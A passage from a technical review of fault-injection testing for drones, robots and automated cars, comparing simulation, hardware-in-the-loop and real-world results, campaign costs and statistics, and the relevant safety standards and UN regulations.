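| Starting position wrong by 1.5 m | 1,856, harmful | 1,869, harmful | 1,400, harmful | None |
| Inconsistent rotation data in the estimator | 4,758, harmful | 4,130, harmful | 3,954, harmful | None |
| Estimator mixes old and new values | 134, harmless | 134, harmless | 214, harmless | None |
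| Bytes of accelerometer readings swapped | 2,841, harmful | 134, harmless | 210,345, harmful | Hardware-in-the-loop misses it |
| Two gyroscope axes swapped | 13,464, harmful | 134, harmless | 272,562, harmful | Hardware-in-the-loop misses it |
| Estimator runs on a sleep timer | 172,849, harmful | 139, harmless | 200, harmless | False alarm in emulation |
| Camera readings timed with another timer | 131,575, harmful | 136, harmless | 202, harmless | False alarm in emulation |
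| Motor variable in the wrong unit | 157, harmful | 192, harmful | 218, harmless | False alarm in both |
| System clock 20% slow | 133, harmless | 135, harmless | 245, harmful | Both miss it |

Six of the ten faults impaired real flight. Emulation revealed five of them and raised three false alarms, for a recall of 83% and a precision of 63%. Hardware-in-the-loop revealed three and raised one false alarm, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 75%. Each setting matched real flight on six of the ten faults, though not the same six.

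These percentages are very uncertain. Finding five of six faults is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The team also chose the faults to cover different types instead of drawing them at random. The reasons for the mismatches are more informative than the rates.

The golden runs gave little warning of any of this, because the drone flew much the same path in every setting.

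### Why the settings disagreed

Four of the faults affected only the controller's calculations, and each had the same effect in all three settings. For example, the drone never took off in any setting when its motor commands were rounded down to zero. It flew normally in all three when its estimator mixed old and new values, although this fault changed 37 lines of code, more than any other. Mandrioli and colleagues warn against reading too much into this masking, because the code no longer follows its specification and could still fail in conditions the test flight did not include, such as wind.

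The other six faults affected timing or the code closest to the hardware. For each, the results in at least one setting differed from those in real flight.

The hardware-in-the-loop tests bypassed the code that reads the motion sensor and fed simulated readings directly into the rest of the software. Both swap faults were in the bypassed code, so the processor never executed them and the flight looked perfect. The emulator also simulated the sensor, so the faulty code ran and the simulated drone crashed, as the real one did.

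The Renode emulator does not keep time accurately. In the original software, the estimator waits for a signal from the motion sensor before each calculation. One fault made it sleep for a fixed time instead, and another made the software time the camera readings with a different timer. The timers on the real processor agree closely enough for the drone to fly normally, but those in the emulator did not, and the simulated flights failed badly.

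The slow-clock fault made the drone's software count 800 ticks a second instead of 1,000, so 1.25 real seconds passed for every second it counted. The real drone flew worse as a result. In both simulated settings, the physics advanced by one millisecond per tick, so it slowed down with the software and the fault had no effect.

The drone's software uses the motor commands to judge whether the drone is in the air. On the real drone, it reads them from the motor hardware. The simulated settings have no motors, so the software reads a variable instead, and the fault had put that variable in the wrong unit. Mandrioli and colleagues accept two interpretations of the result. It may be a false alarm, or it may have exposed a wrong value that the real drone does not use. If a later version of the software used that variable, the fault would affect the real drone too.

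Better equipment could have prevented all three misses on the hardware-in-the-loop bench. Dedicated electronics could feed simulated signals into the processor's pins so that the sensor code runs, and a real-time physics simulation would expose the slow clock. The low recall is therefore specific to this bench, not a general result for hardware-in-the-loop testing.

### How far to trust the real flights

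Real flight is the reference for every verdict in the table, but real flights sometimes fail even without an injected fault. The team first flew the drone 30 times this way, and four flights crashed immediately with no apparent cause. Bitcraze suggests that moving parts inside the motion sensor sometimes get stuck.

If about 13% of flights crash even without the fault, one crash with it is weak evidence that the fault was the cause. Two chance crashes in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. Mandrioli and colleagues made extra flights to rule out a stuck sensor as the cause of the immediate crashes. They did not repeat the faulty flights further because more crashes could have damaged the drone and distorted later tests.

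Some verdicts therefore depend on a single flight. The wrong motor unit raised the real flight's error by 16, just under the limit of 20, and a slightly lower limit would have turned two false alarms into hits. The code is better evidence than the score here, because nothing in the flying drone reads the faulty variable.

The real flights also had no independent record of position, so the team scored them with the drone's own estimate. DriveFI's oracle has the same weakness. When the drone's initial position estimate was wrong by 1.5 metres, it flew to where it calculated the target to be, and from then on its own records showed it in the right place. The fault was detectable in the score because the estimate was wrong at the start. A fault that shifted the estimate slowly would be easier to detect in the simulators, where the true position is available, than in a real flight.

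### No strict hierarchy

Mandrioli and colleagues conclude that the settings do not form a ladder, because the faults found in one are neither a subset nor a superset of those found in another. Their results support this when each simulated setting is compared with real flight, but not when the two simulated settings are compared with each other, because every fault that did harm on the hardware-in-the-loop bench also did harm in emulation. This still contradicts the ladder, which would put the bench's real processor above the emulated one.

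They advise making the settings as different as possible instead of making each as realistic as possible. Settings with different weak points are less likely to miss the same fault, and a disagreement between them helps locate its cause. The slow clock supports this argument, since both simulated settings missed it for the same reason.

A disagreement between settings is useful only to someone who knows what each setting leaves out or distorts. Four faults did harm in emulation but not on the bench. The swapped bytes and swapped axes were real problems, but the two timer faults were false alarms, so the rule "trust the real processor" would have been right half the time. Engineers who knew that the bench skips the sensor code and that the emulator distorts time could have judged all four correctly.

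Following the advice can also create work that the study does not take into account, because any difference between settings can produce false alarms that engineers have to investigate. For these ten faults, the difference between Renode's inaccurate clock and the real processor's produced two false alarms and no hits.

### Why most ArduPilot bugs can still appear in simulation

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) reported a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They selected 228 bug fixes from 29,081 code changes to ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, and worked out what was needed to trigger and observe each bug.

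| What the bug requires | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

By this count, a simulation without any drone hardware could reproduce 218 of the bugs, or 96%. Of the ten exceptions, five concerned code for a specific circuit board, four affected lights or sounds, and one appeared only on hardware with little memory. Many of the reproducible bugs were simple. In one, a copter that was told to arm its motors when they were already armed could not arm them again later. In another, a missing line of code made a motor spin when the operator sent a parachute command.

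Other research supports the view that most bugs have simple triggers. Timperley and colleagues cite a study of 520 software faults from 14 NASA missions, of which 61% did not depend on complex conditions such as timing or the order of operations.

The ArduPilot and Crazyflie results are compatible for several reasons, of which the most important is probably the choice of code. Timperley and colleagues sampled bugs from the modules that control each type of vehicle and left out the libraries that the vehicles share. Faults in sensor drivers, like the Crazyflie's swapped bytes, are more likely to be in shared libraries. The sampled bugs are therefore similar to the four faults in the Crazyflie's calculations, for which the results agreed across all settings.

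The two studies also differed in what they tested. Timperley and colleagues asked whether a simulator could reproduce a bug for someone who already knew how to trigger it, while Mandrioli and colleagues asked whether the bug showed up in one fixed flight. A simulator can reproduce the 81 bugs that need a particular configuration, but a campaign that uses only the default settings would miss most of them. The 96% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on what simulated tests might find.

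The labels are also less certain than test results would be, because the researchers mostly read the fixes and ran the faulty software only in some cases. Two of them labelled each bug separately and disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, and a third person settled the disagreements. The sample contains only bugs that somebody had found and fixed. If ArduPilot's developers did much of their testing in simulation, bugs that appear only in flight would be under-represented.

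The ArduPilot study started from bugs that were known to be real, so it could not measure how often a simulator reports a failure that never happens in the air, as the Crazyflie's emulator did three times.

### Small cars and a rover steered by neural networks

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) is the closest equivalent of the drone study for learned components. It tested three networks that keep a car in its lane (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch). Each drove a 1:16-scale electric car on a real track and a simulated copy of the car on a simulated track. The team matched the simulated camera's field of view and lens to the real one and calibrated the real car's steering to the same range of 25° each way.

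Without faults, the steering commands in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths were not. Testing the network alone would therefore have missed a difference that appeared only in closed loop.

The team then altered the camera images in two ways, and the simulation erred in opposite directions:

- *Corruptions*, which degrade the image in general ways, caused more failures on the physical car than in simulation, and worse ones. The simulation was too mild.
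- *Adversarial examples*, which are changes calculated to mislead a particular network, caused fewer failures on the physical car. The simulation was too severe.

One plausible explanation is that uneven light, camera noise and imperfect steering use up part of the physical car's safety margin before any corruption is added. The same camera noise could spoil an adversarial example, which may depend on exact pixel values. Because the simulated results err in both directions, engineers can't correct them with a single safety factor.

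The oracle for the physical car was fairly weak. The car could not measure its distance from the middle of the lane, so the team trained another neural network, on simulated images made to look real, to estimate it from the onboard camera. Errors in this estimate may explain some of the difference between the two environments. The cars also drove slowly on a closed track without traffic, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to full-size cars.

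Simulation still helped in choosing which physical tests to run. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and recording how much its outputs varied. They report that developers could halve the number of physical tests by using the uncertainty from simulated runs to select them.

The newer *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) gives figures for false alarms and misses. The researchers tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers from camera images, by covering parts of the image with circular patches of noise. A search program looked for patches that changed the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels, and it favoured the parts of the image that most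 influenced the network.

The team ran the patches in the Gazebo simulator and repeated a selection on the physical robot. Nearly every patch that made the simulated robot fail also made the real one fail (precision 0.95), but a third of the patches that made the real robot fail had not done so in simulation (recall 0.67). Patches that caused an early failure in simulation also tended to cause an early one in reality (correlation 0.62).

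The simulation understated the effect of the patches, as it did for corruptions on the small cars. Like adversarial examples, the patches were found by a search, but they carried over to the real robot much better. This may be because each patch had to work on several different images, so it could not rely on the details of one.

Recall depends heavily on which tests engineers repeat on the real machine. Suppose they repeat 100 tests that failed in simulation, and 95 fail again. They also repeat 100 tests that passed in simulation, and 47 of those fail. Recall is then 95 / (95 + 47), or 67%. If they had repeated 300 of the passed tests and the same share had failed, recall would be 95 / (95 + 141), or 40%, even though the robot and simulator were the same. Precision would still be 95%. Sohail and colleagues used a stratified sample, with a set number of tests from each of several groups,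 so their recall may differ from the recall for all the patches they generated.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Low recall shows that a simulator is wrong but not where the error is. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) argues that the difference between simulation and reality consists of many separate gaps, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends identifying the gap before fixing anything.

*Physical AI* suggests checking the plant by sending identical commands to the simulated and the real machine and comparing how they move. If the car stops in 15 metres in the simulator but 18 on the track after the same brake command, the simulated brakes or tyres are wrong. If both stop in 15 metres, engineers have to look for the cause elsewhere, for example in the camera images or the timing.

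The oracle can also cause a mismatch. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that pushes a part into a hole. The simulator counts a success when the part reaches the right depth, but in a real fixture the part might not hold. If a fault weakened the robot's grip, it could be recorded as harmless in simulation but harmful on the real machine, even if the simulator's physics were perfect. To rule this out, engineers need to apply the same safety rule to the same measured quantities in every setting. Neither the drone study nor the small-car study fully did this, because both had to estimate the real machine's position.

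### Neutron beams and injected bit flips

Bit flips in processors are harder to compare because natural ones are rare. Engineers therefore put a chip in a neutron beam, which delivers in hours the radiation that the chip would receive over a very long time in normal use. They run the network in the beam and count its wrong outputs. The result is a *cross-section*,

σ = wrong outputs / neutrons per square centimetre,

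and multiplying it by the natural neutron rate gives the expected number of wrong outputs per hour of normal use.

Software injection instead measures the probability that a bit flip causes a wrong output. Engineers multiply this probability by the expected number of flips to estimate how many wrong outputs will occur. The two estimates should agree if the injected flips are realistic.

In an invented example, a chip produces 50 missed detections after 10 billion neutrons per square centimetre, so σ is 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². At sea level, about 13 fast neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, which gives 65 missed detections per billion hours. Engineers who expect 1,000 flips per billion hours, and find that 1% of injected flips cause a missed detection, estimate 10 missed detections per billion hours, which is too low by a factor of 6.5.

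The real gap can be this large, as in the YOLOv3 test described earlier, where the factor was 8.66. There are at least two possible reasons. A neutron can corrupt many values at once, while the injector changed one bit. The beam also strikes parts of the chip that a software injector can't reach, such as the circuits that schedule the work. The team later corrupted a whole group of parallel threads, which addresses the first problem but only imitates faults in the parts the injector can't reach.

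The factor of nine probably depends on the chip, the network and the memory protection, so it could be quite different for another system. Multiplying all injection results by a single factor would also leave the ranking of the network's layers unchanged, although the beam might reveal a different weakest point.

Nobody knows exactly where each neutron strikes in a beam test, so engineers cannot compare results fault by fault the way the drone study did. They can compare only overall rates, and these are rates of wrong outputs, not hazards.

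### The missing comparison for robot arms

No published study appears to have injected the same faults into a modern robot-arm policy both in simulation and on a physical robot. Tian and colleagues recommend trying EAST's faults and safety rules on physical robots, in other simulators and on other robot designs. Gao and colleagues flipped bits in policies both in simulation and on a real arm, but with different tasks and numbers of flips, so their success rates don't measure how well the simulation predicts the real arm's performance.

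Some groundwork exists for comparing faults across settings. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset from industrial robot arms, uses 1,155 pairs of real and simulated episodes to measure the gap between the two in each phase of a task. It also contains 31,428 simulated episodes with faults such as a collision or a gripper that fails to close.

The way they selected those episodes would cause problems in a comparison of settings. They generated 37,500 episodes with faults and discarded 5,138 of them because the fault had left no trace. This makes sense for training a program to recognise faults, and they acknowledge that it favours faults that are easy to detect. But a fault that leaves no trace in simulation may still do harm on the real arm. Discarding such runs removes possible misses from the comparison, so the simulator's recall will look better than it is.

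### Faults that nobody listed

In every setting so far, engineers inject only the faults in their fault model, and a more realistic setting doesn't add any. If nobody thinks to include a slow clock, a campaign in real flight will miss it, just as a campaign in an emulator would.

The crash of the ExoMars lander in October 2016 cost about $350 million. Timperley and colleagues report that investigators later recreated the circumstances in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too. The simulation could show the failure once someone knew which circumstances to enter, so testers had apparently lacked the right test case rather than a more realistic simulator.

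*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how cyber-physical systems fail and recover, classifies each disturbance by its origin, the part of the system it affects and its effect. The effect can be a wrong value, wrong timing or a mismatch between the controller's assumptions and the machine. The survey finds that most resilience research concerns attackers who corrupt values, while changes to the physical process, such as a different load or more friction, receive the least attention. Only one of the eight defences it classifies in detail addresses timing.

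The neglect of timing is especially concerning given the Crazyflie results. Three of the ten faults affected timing, and the verdict from emulation was wrong for all three.

Bulusu also argues that mismatched assumptions cause a large share of real failures and often escape testing before deployment. For example, the extra weight of a new payload changes how a drone responds, and the drone can become unstable if nobody adjusts the controller. A fault list organised by component could easily omit this failure, because every component works.

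The survey gives no figures for this claim. Its overview of the field depends on one author's choice of examples, and some references do not match the text. For instance, it cites a paper on detecting computer intrusions as the source of a safety controller for vehicles. It also covers defences more than test campaigns, so it is only indirect evidence of which faults testers overlook. Engineers can still use its categories as a checklist to see whether their campaign includes wrong values, wrong timing and wrong assumptions for each part of the machine.

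Engineers could check a fault model more directly by writing it from half of the available incident records and counting how many incidents in the other half it can represent. If 12 of 40 held-back incidents don't fit, the model probably leaves out between 18% and 45% of recorded faults. It probably leaves out a larger share of all faults, because records contain only those that somebody noticed and understood. Bulusu points out that most cyber-physical systems lack the logs needed to reconstruct a failure.

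Real machines have the advantage that they can fail in ways nobody planned. The Crazyflie crashed four times in flights with no injected fault, because of a fault that was not on the team's list and that neither simulated setting could have produced. But the flights did not reveal what the fault was. A stuck sensor is only a possible explanation, and without a confirmed cause engineers cannot confidently add the fault to their next campaign.

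## What each approach costs and how to divide a campaign

Few teams can afford more than a few hundred physical tests, so most have to choose which faults to test physically. That choice depends on what a run costs in each setting and how much a small number of runs can prove.

### Five kinds of cost

A campaign takes work in five places. Engineers build the setting, prepare each fault, run the tests, repair any damage and judge the results. In hours of work, the total is roughly

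hours = *B* + *pK* + (*r* + *j* + *qc*)*R*,

where *B* is the time to build the setting, *p* the time to prepare each of *K* kinds of fault, and *R* the number of runs. Each run takes *r* hours of staff time to carry out and *j* hours to judge. With probability *q* it causes damage that takes *c* hours to repair.

A system model often costs little because one already exists from designing the controller. A simulation needs models of the road, sensors and physics. A digital twin also needs measurements from the real machine, so its budget must include track time. Zheng (2019), in *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems*, cites a study of an electric-motor controller in which a software-only test environment cost about a sixtieth as much as a hardware-in-the-loop one. That ratio comes from one small controller in 2012 and covers only setup costs. Equipment prices also vary a lot. Zheng puts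 a basic real-time server at about $10,000, while Yuan and Kurdahi assume less than $5,000 for a whole bench.

Preparing a fault in a simulation may mean changing one number, but on a car each new kind of fault may need its own valve, relay or software hook, and someone has to check that it can be undone. Engineers can save some of this work by describing faults in seconds and metres from the start, instead of the control cycles used in the junction study.

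Only real hardware needs repairs, and damage to it can also distort later results. A slightly bent rotor, for example, can affect every later flight, so Mandrioli and colleagues stopped repeating the faults that made their drone crash.

Budgets can easily omit the time needed to judge the results. Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, point out that simulation tools report only whether a run succeeded or failed, not why it failed or whether a drone stayed close enough to its planned path. If 5% of 9,604 network injections look harmful and an engineer needs 15 minutes to examine each one, the review takes 120 hours, compared with 27 hours of computer time for the runs.

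A small campaign can take less work on a real car than in simulation. Suppose a simulation takes 600 hours to build, and each run then takes 0.1 hours of an engineer's time, mostly for judging. Equipping an existing test car with hooks and an independent override takes 100 hours. Three people carry out and judge ten track tests in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 hours of work per test. One test in 20 causes damage that takes 12 hours to repair, adding an average of 0.6 hours per test. If the faults take equally long to prepare in both settings, simulation takes less total work only after about 170 runs.

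A team that wants 50 tests of fairly harmless faults might therefore do better to skip the simulation and test on the track. But software updates make simulation more attractive, because it can repeat the whole campaign with little extra work, while track testing needs the same three people again after every update.

The table compares the settings. M marks a result measured in a study described earlier, and R marks an entry based on reasoning, an assumption or an estimate.

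| Setting | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 2.4 seconds for a harmless run of a cruise-control model (M); cheap to build if a design model exists (R) | Could reproduce 4 of a drone's 10 software faults (M) | Exact if the random numbers are fixed (R) | Computing time, drivers and usually the learned component; for a network alone, the consequences of its output (R) |
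| Simulation-based | About 9 minutes per fault with complete driving software (R); up to 12 hours for an emulated drone flight (M) | Revealed 5 of the 6 faults that harmed the real drone, with 3 false alarms (M) | Same safety events in all 1,600 repeated robot-arm runs (M); worse if programs run unsynchronised (R) | Physics and images that nobody has checked against reality (R); a slow clock (M) |
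| Hardware-in-the-loop | 12 minutes per run and under $5,000 per bench (R) | Revealed 3 of the same 6 faults, with 1 false alarm (M) | Same score every time on the drone bench (M) | Code that runs before the simulated signals enter (M) |
| Operational | About ten tests a day, plus staff and repairs (R) | The reference, but only for the faults and conditions tested (R) | 4 of 30 drone flights crashed without an injected fault (M) | Faults too dangerous, too rare or too widespread to cause on purpose (R) |

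The measured entries come from different machines, so they can't be used to rank the settings in general. For the drone, emulation was far slower than real flight, but a crash in emulation doesn't damage any hardware.

### The time for 9,604 runs

A one-point margin of error for a large network requires a sample of 9,604 faults. Testing that sample on the network alone takes about 27 hours at 10 seconds per fault. On one hardware bench, it takes 80 days of continuous running at 12 minutes per run. Physical testing at ten tests a day takes 960 working days, or nearly four years.

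A complete driving simulation takes longer than testing the network alone but less time than the bench. At 9 minutes per run, the sample takes 60 days on one computer, but 100 rented computers could finish it in about 14 hours. Ten benches would cut the bench tests from 80 days to eight. Physical tests with cars are much harder to run in parallel, because every extra car needs its own crew and stretch of track.

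However, these runs are not equivalent. The 10-second run on the network tests one fault on 1,000 recorded pictures, while the 12-minute run on the bench tests one fault in one drive. If a fault is harmful in only one traffic situation out of 20, a single drive will usually miss it.

A team can also accept a larger margin of error. A margin of five points needs 385 runs, which take a little over three days on the bench and about 39 days on the track. Ten points needs 97 runs, or about ten days on the track. Ten days is realistic for a physical campaign, but the result would be something like "between 10% and 30% of these faults are harmful".

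### What thirty clean tests prove

Suppose a car goes through 30 physical tests, each with a different fault drawn at random from the fault space, and no hazard occurs. If the true share of hazardous faults is *p*, the chance of 30 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰. For *p* = 10%, that is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so even a car that fails one time in ten has some chance of a perfect record. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance drops to 5%:

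*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

After 30 clean tests, the hazard rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. If one of the 30 produces a hazard, that limit rises to about 15%. To lower the limit to 1%, the team needs 299 clean tests. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995, or 300 days of testing at ten a day.

Even this conclusion depends on drawing the tests at random. If the engineers inject the same one-second freeze 30 times on the same dry track, the 10% applies only to that freeze on that track, not to a stuck brake. If they pick faults they expect the car to handle, the calculation doesn't apply at all.

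Physical tests are more useful when engineers use them to check a prediction. Suppose the twin predicts that the car will stop 4 metres short of the obstacle after a one-second freeze, and three track runs end 3.7, 4.1 and 3.9 metres short. The twin is then about right for this fault at this speed, which gives engineers some reason to trust its prediction for a 1.1-second freeze. If fault-free runs vary by only a few tenths of a metre, a single run ending 1.5 metres short would have shown that something in the twin was wrong. An oracle that records only pass or fail would not have revealed this error, because the car stops before the obstacle in all four runs.

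### What the usual funnel throws away

Agrawal and his co-authors sort tests for drones and robots into four levels of fidelity: single-component tests, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and the real world. They recommend always working from the lowest level to the highest, partly because failures at lower levels are less dangerous. This order is sound, but teams short of track time often go further and use a lower level as a filter, so that they test only the faults found harmful there at a higher level.

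If only the faults that look harmful in cheap tests go on to expensive ones, the expensive tests can correct false alarms but cannot reveal harmful faults that the cheap tests missed.

Repeating only the simulated failures on the real system can also give false reassurance. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 faults for the braking car, and 100 of them cause a collision. The team repeats those 100 on the track with a soft obstacle, and 90 cause a collision. The simulation's precision is 90%, so the team may well conclude that it has a good simulator. But its recall could be anywhere from less than 10% to nearly 100%, because nobody has tried the other 900 faults on the car.

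The remedy is to test a random sample of the faults that looked harmless. Say the team draws 30 of the 900, which takes three more days on the track, and two of them prove harmful. The estimate is

900 × 2/30 = 60 misses,

and recall is about 90 / (90 + 60), or 60%.

This estimate is very uncertain. With two harmful faults out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 0.8% to 22%, so the number of misses could be from 7 to about 200, and recall from 31% to 93%. If 120 tests had found eight harmful faults, the estimate would still be 60 misses, but the range would narrow to roughly 25 to 115. Even if none of the 30 had been harmful, there could be as many as 85 misses.

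Even so, the check is worth three days. The team learns that its simulator probably misses dozens of dangerous faults, which 100 confirmations could not have revealed. It also has two examples to investigate. If both have the same cause, such as a simulated clock that slows down together with the software, the engineers can correct the simulator and run all 900 again. The old estimate then no longer applies, so they need a new random sample to measure how much the correction helped.

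Spending all 30 tests on near misses, the faults that left the simulated car with a small safety margin, will probably find more harmful faults if the simulator's errors are small. But it would not find faults whose effect the simulator leaves out altogether, such as the drone's slow clock. A reasonable compromise is to split the tests between the near misses and the other faults, and to weight the results by the size of each group. If 200 of the 900 faults are near misses and each group gets 15 tests, a harmful fault found among the near misses represents about 13 faults, and one found among the others represents about 47.

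The 30 tests need the same safeguards as the rest, because they check whether the simulation was correct in showing these faults to be harmless.

A team can apply the same check between any two settings. It takes the least time at the first step, from a block diagram to a simulation, where running 300 randomly chosen "harmless" faults takes about two days of computer time.

### Learning from machines in service

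A random check can show what a simulator gets wrong about the listed faults, but engineers need data from machines in service to learn how often each fault occurs, how long it lasts and whether the list is complete.

The most detailed example, *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes from data centres. It uses 72,550 repair tickets, collected over four years on one type of AI computer, to find what the operator's fault-injection tests had left out. It presents a graph of how faults spread between four layers: the hardware, its firmware, the software that diagnoses problems and the software that orders repairs. Each link is one way for a fault to get from one place to another.

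The existing plan of 233 tests exercised only 21% of the links. A 384-test plan for a newer type of computer covered 25%. The extra tests made little difference because they too examined each layer separately, whereas 49% of the tickets involved a fault that had crossed from one layer to another. Tickets that spanned all four layers took 36.5 days to resolve on average, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one layer.

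Kulkarni and colleagues then had a program choose tests that exercised the missing links, and it covered the whole graph within 9 to 12 rounds on each type of computer. Most of this evidence comes from replaying old records and analysing designs, but they also tested four links on physical machines and confirmed all four. Full coverage means only that the program reached every link someone had drawn in the graph. They acknowledge that their list of faults would omit a kind of failure that has never occurred.

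The method could apply to vehicles even if the numbers do not. In the braking car, a frozen image might lead to a wrong speed estimate in the tracker, which might then lead to a late brake command. If service records show this whole chain occurring and the campaign has tested only the camera and the brakes separately, the engineers know to add a test of the whole chain.

Service data can correct each part of a fault model. The Toyota recall described at the beginning involved freezes of up to 1.8 seconds, so a campaign that stopped at one second would have missed the most dangerous ones. Data on how often faults occur also change the priorities. Suppose a camera freezes 30 times per million hours of driving and 2% of freezes are harmful, while a brake valve jams once per two million hours and 60% of jams are harmful. The freezes then cause 0.6 harmful events per million hours and the jams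 only 0.3, although each jam is much more likely to be harmful.

The records are incomplete because, if a car doesn't timestamp its camera frames, a freeze that has no consequences goes unrecorded. Most of the freezes on file will therefore be harmful ones, and an engineer relying on them would greatly overestimate the share of freezes that cause harm and greatly underestimate how often freezes occur.

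To correct a digital twin, engineers can inject the recorded fault into it at the recorded moment and compare the result with what the real car did. Suppose the real car, braking from 20 m/s, stopped 3 metres later than the twin. Either adding 0.15 seconds of delay or weakening the brakes from 6 to 5.5 m/s² would make the twin match, but the two corrections give different stopping distances at other speeds. From 10 m/s, the extra delay adds 1.5 metres and the weaker brakes add only about 0.75. A second incident or a single track test at a lower speed can show which correction is right. Without it, the team might correct the wrong part, and the twin would then mispredict the next fault.

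Engineers should also keep some incidents out of the correction and use them only to test the result, because a twin adjusted to fit 20 incidents will reproduce those 20 fairly well even if its physics is wrong.

### Choosing a setting for each type of fault

The causes of the mismatches in the drone study suggest that the best place to inject a fault depends on its type.

| Type of fault | Where to do most of the runs | What to check on real hardware |
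|---|---|---|
| Logic | System model or simulation with the real software | A few ordinary drives |
| Timing | Hardware bench held to real time | The age of commands on the moving machine |
| Sensor | Network on recorded data, then closed-loop simulation | A covered, misaligned or unplugged sensor |
| Actuator | System model or twin | Track tests, starting at low speed |
| Computing hardware | Network in its onboard number format, then the onboard processor | Chips in a neutron beam |
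| Fleet-wide | Simulated vehicles connected to the real support centre | An exercise with staff and emergency services |

*Logic faults* carry over best from simulation to the physical machine, as the drone's four calculation faults did. If the simulation runs the same code as the machine, there is little reason to run many physical tests of a wrong formula.

Cheap settings are least accurate for *timing faults*, and the drone's emulator gave wrong results for all three. A bench is more accurate only if its physics runs on a separate clock, which the drone's bench lacked.

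*Sensor faults* need to be tested in more than one setting. Recorded images can show how mud on the lens affects the network's detections, and a closed-loop simulation can show how the car responds to those detections. Neither runs the camera's own software, so testing how that software handles a disconnection still requires unplugging a real camera.

For *actuator faults*, equations can cover thousands of combinations of speed, load and brake strength in a few hours. They are least accurate at the limit of grip, so physical tests should focus there, as far as safety allows. Testing real brakes or a real steering rack on a bench is a useful intermediate step, since a jammed actuator there can't send a car off the track.

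*Faults in computing hardware* are hard to inject realistically in any setting. Injection can rank the vulnerable parts of a network, but the rates it gives may be several times too low, as the comparison with the neutron beam suggested. Driving a complete car adds little unless engineers want to know whether it recovers after its computer restarts.

*Fleet-wide faults*, such as the overload during the San Francisco power cut, don't show up in any test of one vehicle, however realistic.

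Many faults belong to two types. A camera driver delivering the same frame twice, for example, is a sensor logic fault that also affects timing. For these faults, it is safer to choose the setting that suits the type cheap settings handle worst, which in this example is timing.

A plan for the braking car could look like this, with invented numbers. The team spends a weekend injecting 9,604 faults into the network on recorded drives. It then simulates 2,000 faults in closed loop, which takes about 30 hours on ten computers, and repeats 500 of them on the bench in 100 hours. They include every timing fault and a random sample of the faults that looked harmless. That leaves ten days on the track, or 100 tests:

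- 20 tests measure braking and steering without an injected fault, including full braking on a wet surface, to correct the twin.
- 15 golden runs, spread over the ten days, show how much the results vary and whether the car has changed.
- 20 tests repeat faults that were harmful in simulation or on the bench.
- 30 tests repeat randomly chosen faults that looked harmless.
- 15 tests stay in reserve for results that don't make sense.

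The braking measurements should come before the large simulation. Otherwise, if the twin's brakes turn out to be too strong, the team would have to repeat all 2,000 simulated runs. The reserve also matters, because finding a mismatch is most useful while the car, crew and recording equipment are still at the track.

### What standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car-safety standard on malfunctions, lists fault injection among its test methods for hardware, software and the two combined. It sorts safety requirements into four levels, from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. It recommends fault injection more strongly towards level D, but a team may use other methods if it can justify them.

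Some of the standard's targets imply a number of injections, although it sets no general one. The level D target is for safety mechanisms to cover at least 99% of the relevant hardware faults, weighted by how often each fault occurs. To support that figure by random injection alone, a team would need 299 injections with no uncovered faults, by the same calculation as for the track tests. It would also have to draw the faults in proportion to their real rates, which is usually harder.

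ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and cases where a network's output is not good enough. Engineers can test the effects of hardware errors by injecting bit flips, but to test for inadequate output they have to give an intact network difficult scenes, which is outside fault injection as defined here. ISO/TS 5083:2025, a newer document on automated driving, also covers the period after release. The contents list in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* shows sections on collecting field data and managing changes, and an annex on AI.

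### What regulations require

Unlike standards, regulations bind manufacturers. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes by itself on certain roads and the driver takes over on request. As part of the approval, the authority applies output signals that imitate an internal fault in an individual unit and checks how the system reacts. The law therefore requires fault injection in a complete vehicle, but the authority only has to do it for at least one unit, and it does not test several failures at once. A pass is useful evidence about that unit, and the manufacturer has to supply the rest. According to the document register GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments to the regulation in September 2026, on safety management and on driving in several countries.

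The newest UN rules cover automated driving in general. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the same requirements in two forms, because countries belong to two different treaties. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. They also have to demonstrate the driving system's safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, record safety-relevant data, and keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform in service.

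The rules set no single pass mark. They rely on a safety case, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and the authorities can judge the manufacturer's test environments and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. This suits fault injection fairly well, since no fixed list of faults would fit every vehicle. It also depends heavily on the authority's skill. A manufacturer that reports 10,000 simulated faults without a collision has proved little if its simulator has low recall, and an inspector has to know to ask about recall.

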